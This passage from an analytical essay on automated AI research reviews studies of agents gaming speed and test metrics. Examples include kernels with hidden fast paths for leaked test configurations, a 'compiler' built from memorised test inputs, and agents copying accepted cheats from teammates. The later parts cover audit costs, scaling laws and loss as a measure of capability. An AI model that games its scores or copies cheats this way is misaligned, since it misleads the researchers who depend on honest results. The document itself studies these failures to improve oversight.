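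So eleven of the sixteen count as gaming. Four of the 37 wins that passed were also gamed. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and these four kernels each contained a fast path written for it. That brings the total to 15 of 53 wins. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the runs, the fast paths that depended on them disappeared. On one task, the speed of GPT-5.5's kernel on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times.

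At least one of the fifteen looks more like unintentional overfitting. Opus 4.7 rewrote a subroutine that the kernel used three times per thread in the measured setting and fifteen times in the held-out one. The new version was 2.1 times as fast in the measured setting, but three times slower in the held-out one because the chip ran out of fast storage. The code doesn't check whether it is being tested, and the model's notes never mention the held-out setting. The 30% failure rate is a rough figure because all runs used one chip, with one search per model and task.

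### Fewer gamed results along a line of agents

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found signs that an agent games the score less as it improves its own research methods. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of a research agent but leaves the underlying language model unchanged. It runs each new version on a set of tasks and keeps a version only if its solutions do better on private data. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

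The researchers then measured gaming on GPU kernels, which had played no part in the selection. An agent optimised each kernel for speed in isolation, and the researchers inserted the result into a real training program. They counted a kernel as gamed if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but, in training, crashed or kept less than half of that speedup. Over 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the gaming rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for the final one. The rate was also 39% for an agent that engineers at the company had developed over two years.

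These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases out of 38. If the cases were independent, the fall from 21 to 12 would be about two standard errors. The final agent leads the human-designed one by three cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some innocent failures also meet the definition, as Gallego's last category shows.

Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites lowered the rate. One candidate is a reminder, which the final agent adds to every request for code, that private data will decide the score and that general solutions are safer. The hidden grade also filtered out many false improvements. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the score it could see. In one case, the final agent found and fixed a bug that made a scoring script fail every test case whenever one failed. The fix was correct, but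 an agent that can edit its own scoring script could also introduce errors into it.

A similar gap appears in ordinary programming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, whichever search method guided it. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and among the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size.

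Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. The term fits the agent whose "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But a database whose features work separately and fail when combined may just be badly written, and human programmers write such databases too.

### Copying a cheat that passed

Research agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's results, so if one agent games the score, others can copy its solution. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how this happens. The agents solved programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report the test.

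Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, a shared file listed what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in it, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of the effect comes from the system's approval itself. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw only an empty record.

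Many agents copied a cheat even after it had been rejected. In one experiment an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing the rejected code. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass a test that no correct program could pass. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, but only if they came early. With one cheater in the team and no label on the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

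A keep-or-revert loop also records the changes it accepts, and a single agent reads its own record. Vaid tested something close to this by showing agents a cheat. When it appeared as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared as a teammate's. If a gamed edit gets into the history of an autoresearch run, the agent may well treat such edits as acceptable and make more. The effect was weaker in fresh agents that had only the first agent's written notes. On a new problem, 39% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents with no exposure.

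Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that honest work couldn't pass, which is rarer in machine learning research than an imperfect score. Most of the detailed experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but the models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Choosing a well-behaved model offers some protection, but a model's behaviour depends on the setting. Claude Code memorised nothing in the Quran study, while another Claude model was the most persistent at gaming the CIFAR-10 speedrun.

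### What the defences cost in human time

Keeping the scoring code out of the agent's reach is the easiest defence, and every serious setup should do it. But none of the gamed solutions in the CIFAR-10 speedrun, the Quran study or Gallego's kernels required editing the scorer. Ganesan reports four cases in which agents gamed a scorer that was too lenient, usually within one round, even though a separate program did the scoring. Each time, somebody has to notice the loophole and write a stricter scorer.

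Agents can take over part of that job, as they did in Ganesan's autonomous runs. In the earlier campaigns, which produced the main results, a human operator working with an AI assistant wrote the scorers and rechecked every result. Agents are still weak at designing good tests. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an agent built a benchmark with no human direction. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it, so the benchmark was hardly useful for comparing strong models. With detailed human instructions and source material, the agent built one on which Opus 5 scored 66.

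A program can run hidden tests, so they need little reading, but somebody has to choose them well. Gallego recommends conditions that a model can neither look up nor guess. Two of the held-out tests caught tuned kernels only because they used sizes such as 192 and 1,536, while the models had tuned them for powers of two. The tests must also measure speed. Eight of the nine kernels that were tuned for the measured cases and slow elsewhere would have passed a hidden test that checked only for correct answers.

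Independent reruns take almost no human time for a small task. Two hundred runs of a two-second recipe take under seven minutes. Reruns remove the benefit of a lucky run or a fast machine, but they repeat any trick built into the recipe, so someone still has to decide what the measured time should include.

That decision usually requires an audit. Gallego found that a simple text search for branches on configuration values takes seconds and flags every kernel that games the test through an explicit check. It misses subtler cases, such as the subroutine that ran out of fast storage and a kernel with one constant wrong by 5 in about 8.6 billion. Vaid's AI reviewer did well because the programs were short and all the cheats were of one known kind. Li and colleagues built HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can locate reward hacks, and found that current agents don't do it well enough.

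So for now people have to do the difficult audits, but they only need to check the changes that the loop keeps. Karpathy's two-day run kept 20 of 700. If an expert spent an hour on each of the 20, at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, the audit would cost $2,000, or 14 times as much as the computing (about $144 for two days on one GPU at $3 an hour).

Supervising the agents during the run takes additional work. Prime Intellect intervened around 100 times in the speedrun work, which involved about 10,000 training runs. Most of these interventions were only checks on what an agent was doing, which a monitoring agent later took over. Others were necessary because the agents had broken the speedrun's rules.

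The timing of an audit also matters, because in a keep-or-revert loop an edit that games the metric on the first night can affect every later choice. If an auditor removes that edit at the end, some of the legitimate changes made after it may stop helping, and the agent has to test them again.

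## Do gains found in small experiments hold in large training runs?

A training recipe may fail on a much larger model even if an agent tested it honestly, reran it with fresh seeds and scored it on fresh data. Developers care most about the large model, which is also by far the most expensive one to test on.

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. *nanochat*, Karpathy's compact program for training a chat model, matches GPT-2 with about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes two hours on eight GPUs and costs about $48. Developers trained the leading models of 2025 with roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, judging by the figures in Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), or 250,000 to 2.5 million times as much as nanochat. At nanochat's price per operation, one such run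 would cost $12 million to $120 million. Developers won't do 84 of them to confirm that a change lowers the loss by 0.0005, so they have to predict the result from smaller runs.

### Fitting a curve and extending it

They do this with scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its training compute, size or data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that such a curve holds for a given architecture and algorithm, so a new training method gets a curve of its own. A common form is:

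loss = irreducible loss + A × C^(−α)

C is the compute, and researchers fit A and α to their runs. No model can remove the irreducible loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, the reducible loss, shrinks as compute grows, and α sets how fast. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an α of 0.093 for Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. At that α, ten times the compute removes only about 19% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute.

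Because the curve of loss against compute is so flat, a small improvement in loss is equivalent to a much larger increase in compute. Lowering the reducible loss by 2% has the same effect as using 24% more compute. The compute-equivalent gain, here 1.24, is the factor by which the old method's compute must be multiplied to reach the new method's loss.

To estimate the gain at a scale they can't afford to explore, researchers usually proceed like this:

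1. Choose several compute budgets, each a few times larger than the last.
2. At each budget, train models of several sizes and keep the lowest loss. A model that is too big for its budget sees too little text, and one that is too small can't make good use of the text it sees.
3. Fit a curve through the lowest losses, once for the old method and once for the new one.
4. Extend both curves to the size of the planned model.
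5. Train a few larger models and check whether they land on the curves.

*Scaling Laws*, a guide to nanochat's experiments, describes a sweep of 28 runs, covering four compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP at each of seven depths (numbers of layers). The sweep uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost about $150. Comparing two methods takes two such sweeps. In notes reproduced in *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)* (2026), Karpathy argues that developers should think of themselves as optimizing a whole family of models, with compute as the one setting they adjust. The fitted curve gives them confidence before they pay for "the big run".

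### Carrying the settings over with muP

A larger model usually needs different settings, above all a different learning rate. Each output of a layer is a sum over all the layer's inputs. With a common optimizer such as Adam, each step changes every weight by roughly the same amount, which the learning rate sets. A layer with 4,096 inputs adds up 16 times as many of these changes as a layer with 256, so its output can change 16 times as much. A learning rate that suited the small model may therefore ruin training for the large one.

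Maximal update parametrization, or muP, adjusts a network's starting weights and learning rates to its width so that one training step changes a layer's output by about the same amount at every width. For hidden layers trained with Adam, the learning rate is inversely proportional to width, so a rate of 0.0032 at width 256 becomes 0.0002 at width 4,096. Researchers can then search for the best settings on a small model, which takes little compute, and convert them for a large one.

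The theory behind muP is mainly about width. Researchers need further rules for the length of training or the strength of regularization (penalties that keep the weights small), and they often find these by experiment. nanochat tunes everything at depth 12 and lowers one such penalty in inverse proportion to the length of the training text, for example from 0.2 to 0.08 when the text is 2.5 times as long. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate at several sizes and fitted a smooth function through the results.

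These rules matter for judging research because a good method with the wrong settings looks like a bad method. SGD, an older and simpler optimizer than Adam, long seemed unfit for training Transformers. But Gundlach and colleagues cite a later study that found a very small gap between the two once SGD had the right settings. An agent that tries an idea on a larger model and sees it fail has to rule out wrong settings before it drops the idea.

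### When two curves cross

Even with perfect settings at every size, a method that wins in small runs can lose in large ones. As an invented example, suppose a baseline has a reducible loss of C^(−0.10) and a new method has 0.90 × C^(−0.08), where C is compute measured in multiples of one small experiment.

| Compute C | Baseline | New method | New method compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
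| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 10% better |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.749 | 6% better |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.623 | 1% better |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.518 | 3% worse |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.431 | 8% worse |

An agent testing at C = 1 would keep the new method, and its score would support that choice, since the baseline needs 2.9 times the compute to reach the same loss. But the new method's loss falls more slowly as compute grows. The two methods have equal loss where 0.90 × C^0.02 = 1, which gives C = (1/0.90)^50, or about 194. At C = 10,000, the baseline could reach the new method's loss with less than half the compute.

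Running both methods at C = 1 and C = 10 would reveal the danger, because the lead shrinks from 10% to 6%, but it would locate the crossing only roughly. If the measured difference between the exponents is 0.02 ± 0.006, the crossing could lie anywhere from about 58 to 1,900, so a developer planning a run at C = 500 still wouldn't know which method to use.

The opposite mistake, discarding a method that would be better at scale, is harder to notice. If the new method had the steeper curve instead, it would be 11% worse at C = 1 and 8% better at C = 10,000. A keep-or-revert loop would discard it after one run, and no larger run would follow to correct the error.

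### Evidence that gains carry over

After the two-day search, Karpathy applied the agent's 20 changes to a model with 24 layers, twice as many as the agent had worked with. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The agent had chosen its changes by validation loss, but nanochat's leaderboard measures the time until a model beats GPT-2 on CORE, a collection of language tasks. The gain therefore held on a different metric as well as in a larger model.

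Kahn calls the second model "still fairly small", however. If the width and the amount of training text grow with the depth in the usual way, doubling the depth gives about eight times as many parameters and takes about 64 times the compute. A leading model takes 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 250,000 times more than the second model. On a logarithmic scale, Karpathy's test therefore covered about a quarter of the increase in compute from the first model to a leading one.

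The 11% gain also measures 20 changes together, so some of them may have had no effect at the larger size, or done harm that the others made up for. nanochat does require contributors' changes to work at every depth, which is a sensible rule and easy to apply. A larger gain on the leaderboard that month came from a switch to a different training data set, which had just cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, and autoresearch doesn't let its agent change the data.

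METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 people and teams set on the nanoGPT speedrun's wall-clock track between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The clearest case of a gain transferring to large training runs is Muon, an optimizer that a contributor invented for the third record. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it for models thousands of times larger than the speedrun's 124-million-parameter model.

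Most of the speed-up, however, came from ideas that contributors brought in from elsewhere:

| Origin of the idea | Share of the 31-fold speed-up |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6× |

Some techniques that researchers already used in bigger models, such as rotary position embeddings (a way of encoding word order), also helped a small one. This is what you'd expect if the same methods work best at both sizes, although the record includes only the borrowed techniques that worked. METR expects that tricks which help only at small scale probably won't carry over to models with more than 100 billion parameters.

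Barnett listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time, and estimated how much compute the paper introducing each one used. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 GPUs. The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all its experiments, as much as nanochat now uses to train a single GPT-2-grade model.

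Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations, because they compute mathematically the same thing more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some still need a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s for a short time.

These figures show how little compute people used to find the ideas, not how much it took to establish that the ideas would last. Barnett counts only the experiments in the first paper on each idea, leaving out failed attempts and the later, larger tests that persuaded the developers of Llama and DeepSeek to rely on it. The compute used to develop a typical innovation is also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

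The best direct support for relying on small tests comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They trained a modern Transformer and an older version that lacked four refinements introduced after 2017, both at sizes from 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The two scaling curves were almost parallel, so a test at any size in that range would have favoured the same version by about the same factor. Most of the refinements individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

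Even for such changes, gains don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes they had tested, including the switch to the Transformer, the gain was 7.9-fold, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7-fold. Autoresearch avoids this problem because each edit has to help on top of the edits already in place. A developer who collects ideas from separate searches has to test them together.

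### Advances that need compute

Some advances are worth far more at large scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it gives little or even does harm at low compute but a large benefit at high compute. They tested the distinction on two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 and 110 million parameters. These are the compute-equivalent gains, where a value below 1 means that the change made training less efficient:

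| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some of the earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parallel parts of the attention mechanism share some calculations) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization (rescales values inside the network) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention (a faster attention routine) | 3.48 | 1.80 |

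The two attention methods hurt performance in the smaller model and almost matched the baseline in the larger one, which fits the definition of a compute-dependent advance. An agent that tested them only at 50 million parameters would have rejected both.

The experiment is too small to prove much more than that. The last three rows contain the advances that Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-independent, yet the combined gain fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. Another such drop would make the combination worse than using none of the techniques, although almost every large model uses techniques of this kind. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. All the runs also stopped after 50,000 steps, when full training takes about 600,000. The published losses are also inconsistent with the published gains. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418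 against the baseline's 3.542, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

Gundlach and colleagues have stronger evidence from the switch from LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling until about 2017, to Transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the two fitted curves continue to the compute of notable models in 2023, the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and all the advances they considered reduced it by a factor of 3,360. By this estimate, two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from a few refinements that help about equally at every scale and together gave a factor of about 2.6.

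In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, fitted curves to small models and concluded that a growing compute budget should go more into the size of the model than into its training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion, a rule that researchers call Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. Kaplan's team had followed the standard method carefully, but the two rules give nearly the same efficiency within the range they tested. At 2023 levels of compute, Kaplan's rule would be less efficient by a factor of about 3.7.

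Gundlach's own conclusion depends on the same kind of extrapolation. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, objects that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so extending the results to 10²³ means extrapolating across five powers of ten. Over that distance, a small change in slope greatly changes the result. An earlier version of the study put the Transformer's advantage at 6.3 times for 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times for 3 × 10¹⁶. A straight line through those two points on a logarithmic graph reaches about 14,000 times at 10²³ FLOP. If the line were a tenth less steep, it would reach only about 6,300 times.

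Epoch AI also suspects that better training data explains much of what people have attributed to better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so their study can't settle this. Still, the Transformer's lead tripled or quadrupled within the range they measured, and I find that hard to explain away.

Researchers disagree about which ideas are scale-dependent. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model activates only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. Sanderson and colleagues class the design as compute-dependent and estimate its gain at 7 to 11 times, mostly from comparisons between large models. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a constant factor of 2, which they take from the literature. Neither team tested the design, in Sanderson and colleagues' case because their models were too small for it.

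### Which ideas can a small run rank?

Karpathy's plan of promoting only the best small-scale ideas to larger models would save a lot of compute. Suppose a developer has 100 ideas and three model sizes, and a run at each size uses ten times as much compute as a run at the size below. If a run at the smallest size uses one unit, testing every idea at the largest size uses 100 × 100 = 10,000 units. Testing all 100 ideas at the smallest size, the best ten at the middle size and the best one at the largest uses 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 units.

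The plan assumes that small runs rank ideas in roughly the right order, even if they mismeasure the size of each gain. The history of the Transformer partly supports this. Its advantage over the LSTM was far smaller in Gundlach's smallest runs than at large scale, but it was still ahead, so a developer who picked the better performer for larger runs would have chosen correctly. The order also mostly seems to hold for ideas that speed up a calculation and for refinements of an established design, which agents have so far found more often than anything else.

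*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption before using a smaller experiment. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent must improve one part of a machine learning method, and full-size experiments would often cost too much. The benchmark accepts a reduced version of a task only if it reproduces the published ranking of known methods, since a version that ranks those methods wrongly is unfit for judging new ones.

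Passing the test is weaker evidence. In the invented example, a developer could have five older methods that all scale as C^(−0.10), with different constant factors. Runs at C = 1 would rank these five correctly, so the setting would pass. But those runs would also rank the new method first, which would be wrong at C = 10,000. The test works for new methods that scale like the old ones, and nobody knows whether a really new idea does.

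Lyu and colleagues also let agents decide how to divide compute between small and large runs. On five pretraining tasks, each agent could train models with 51, 124, 199 or 345 million parameters. Its compute budget was enough for two full runs at the largest size or about 13 at the smallest. Most of the agents did worse than with a fixed allowance of full-size runs. Only GPT-5.4 did better, and it used little of its budget. Claude Opus 4.6 used much of its budget and did worse. These models date from early 2026, and stronger ones may choose their experiments better. The result does show that being able to run small tests doesn't help an agent much if it can't tell which results to trust.

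Small runs cannot usefully rank some ideas. The most important area where this may happen is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Suppose a small model and a large model each make 64 attempts at a hard task. If the small model succeeds once in a thousand tries on average, it has about a 6% chance of getting even one success to learn from. If the large model succeeds once in 20, its chance is about 96%. The gain from a better learning rule would therefore be clear in the large model and barely visible in the small one. Easier tasks would give the small model more successes to learn from, but the best training recipe for easy tasks may not be the best for hard ones.

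There is little evidence on this question. Barnett left reinforcement learning out of the count of innovations, and Gundlach and colleagues left it out of their study, though they mention that its effects may depend on scale. They also warn that some algorithms may lower performance in small models and raise it in large ones. If so, limited compute restricts which ideas people can discover as well as how far they can use them, a point that Epoch AI applies to forecasts of a software-only takeoff. To avoid missing these algorithms, a laboratory can reserve some large runs for ideas that did badly in small ones. Those runs use chips that could have gone to ideas that have already shown gains, and finding an idea takes more chips if it only helps at a larger scale.

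## What does a falling loss fail to measure?

A change to a training recipe can lower the loss of even a very large model without making it more useful. The loss measures how well the model predicts the next word of existing text, but people usually want something else from it, such as working software or a correct proof. A drop in loss from 0.81 to 0.80 matters to them only if the model also gets better at producing those.

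### The case for loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) argues that the many techniques behind a modern AI product mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If so, a better predictor should eventually improve everything that depends on it.

His evidence is OpenAI's own record since GPT-3.5, which the company measured on a held-out set of its internal source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on the post, lists the abilities that Pachocki links to each level. OpenAI uses natural logarithms, so a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, on a geometric average. The third column converts the other losses in the same way:

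| Model | Loss per token | Average probability of the correct token | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

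When OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects more equally important abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the average probability reaches one half. He doesn't know which ones, and thinks that perhaps nobody tests for them today. Mowshowitz quotes a similar remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

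Pachocki also argues that benchmarks (sets of tasks with known answers) stop being useful because models soon solve nearly everything in them, while loss has been the same yardstick for years. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete. Raschka finds it fascinating that loss still correlates so well with perceived performance, given that it measures prediction and not success at tasks.

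This is good evidence that loss and ability have improved together over several years. It is weaker evidence that lower loss caused the improvement in ability, because later models usually differ in other ways too, such as how they were trained after pretraining.

The curve also has measurement problems. OpenAI admits that it has little held-out code for the test, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer scheme cut the same file into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss of 1.01 per token instead of 0.91, a shift larger than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects that the shape of the curve comes from this kind of problem, and points out that recent models train with more focus on code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. Tests on open models,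 described below, suggest that using code instead of web text matters little.

Nobody knows how low the loss can go, either, and Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his measure. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the reducible loss if the irreducible loss were 0.60, but only 15% if it were 0.30.

### A research tool and a basis for a limit

Pachocki also wants to use loss to slow AI development down. He proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan replied on 4 December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives them as follows:

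1. Loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning.
2. Developers can shift the number through the way they set up training or format the evaluation.
3. A limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

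The two uses create different incentives. A researcher comparing two recipes wants an accurate loss, but a developer who has to stay above a limit benefits when a model looks worse than it is. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

A research agent has the opposite incentive, to make the loss look lower than the model's quality justifies, so the third drawback doesn't apply to it. The first does, because an agent that keeps whatever lowers the pretraining loss can't recognise a better method of reinforcement learning.

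Kaplan would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research together. Anthropic intends to share such data with OpenAI and others.

### Nearly the same loss, 22 points apart

To support the first drawback, Kaplan sets OpenAI's published losses beside scores on a capability index. oaoage gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
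|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but finished 12 points behind o3, so choosing by loss would have meant picking a lower-scoring model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

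Epoch AI's own index, which combines many benchmarks, also shows the gap, though it is somewhat smaller. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an older version of the index, in which three releases of GPT-4o score between 128.3 and 129.8 and o3 scores 146.8, a difference of 17 to 18.5 points. The confidence intervals don't overlap. The highest upper bound for any GPT-4o release is 133.0, and the lower bound for o3 is 143.9.

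The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers began training pretrained models further with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced o1 and o3. GPT-4.5 continued the older approach, with ten times more pretraining than the models before it. By Kaplan's figures, this put it ten points above GPT-4o, less than half of o3's lead.

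Loss misses the gain from reasoning because it measures the probability a model immediately assigns to each next token. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and the benefit appears only when the model has room to do so. Pachocki also concedes that such reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, before it began falling much faster in 2026. A research agent that tracked only loss would have concluded that OpenAI had hardly improved its models between those releases.

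Ivanov estimated how much progress loss leaves out, using 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The study measured each base model's loss on text written after all the models' training data ended. It then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its base loss and release date:

score = a + b × base loss + c × release date

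The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. At the same base loss, a model released a year later scores 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of that gain (52%, interval 35% to 75%) occurs without any change in loss. Results were similar whether Ivanov measured loss on web text, code or miscellaneous material.

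Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models, which is far from certain. Developers under a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning than they did in these 18 months, so progress might slow less. But some of the 6.9 points may come from developers tuning models to the benchmarks in the index. The estimate is rough, but it fits Mowshowitz's view that loss misses at least half the picture.

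### When the training data change

Loss can also mislead within pretraining. If two recipes use the same training data, the model with the lower validation loss has learned more from it, but if their data differ, the loss also depends on how closely each training set resembles the validation text. For example, if the validation set consists of forum posts, a model trained on forum posts will probably have a lower loss than one trained on encyclopedia articles, even if the second model answers questions better.

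Patel and Han (2026) ran into this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, when they tried to separate the effects of better data from those of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one open model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections began with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and ended with far larger ones made with more sophisticated filters. Patel and Han trained combinations of recipes and collections at budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

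Because the training data varied, Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, better data had reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, and data accounts for about two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. The gains were mostly independent, since a formula that adds one effect for the data and one for the model explained 88% of the variance in scores.

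If the result holds more widely, automatic scoring works best for the smaller part of the gain. A loop like autoresearch can judge a new optimizer by validation loss because the data stay fixed. An agent that is also allowed to change the data could lower the loss by training on text that resembles the validation set, without making the model more useful. Autoresearch prevents this by locking the data, but this also rules out improvements like nanochat's switch to a new data set.

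An agent can still score data research cheaply by using benchmarks. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past improvements in training data seem to be ones automated researchers could test by training on different data and comparing results. At nanochat's price per operation, one run of 10¹⁹ FLOP costs about $12. Testing seven recipes on each of seven data sets would take 49 runs, or about $600 per seed.

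But results from these small-model tests may not hold for large models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit a lot from careful selection of text because they can store so little, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. A strict filter also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which gives worse results than a larger, less filtered collection. An agent testing filters on a small model could easily choose one that is too strict for a large model.

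The 3.7 probably understates the value of model research as well. Patel and Han think its main contribution was making larger training runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and an experiment at a small fixed budget can't measure that. Both reservations suggest that data contributed less than two thirds of the gain in the largest models.

### An agent that takes its metric as given

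Outside language modelling, too, an agent can raise a score for weeks without checking whether it is the right one to raise. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Karpathy's loop to run more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system.

One part sorts books into nested clusters. Books that share a first code belong to the same broad cluster, books that also share a second code belong to a narrower one, and so on. The main score, weighted coherence, measures how similar the books in a cluster are:

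weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarities at the first three levels. Random assignment gives 0.26, and the engineers' hand-tuned version reached 0.348. The agent found that it could raise the score just by increasing the number of available codes. More codes mean smaller clusters, and books in smaller clusters tend to be more alike. The deep levels ended up with a single book per cluster, which is useless for browsing.

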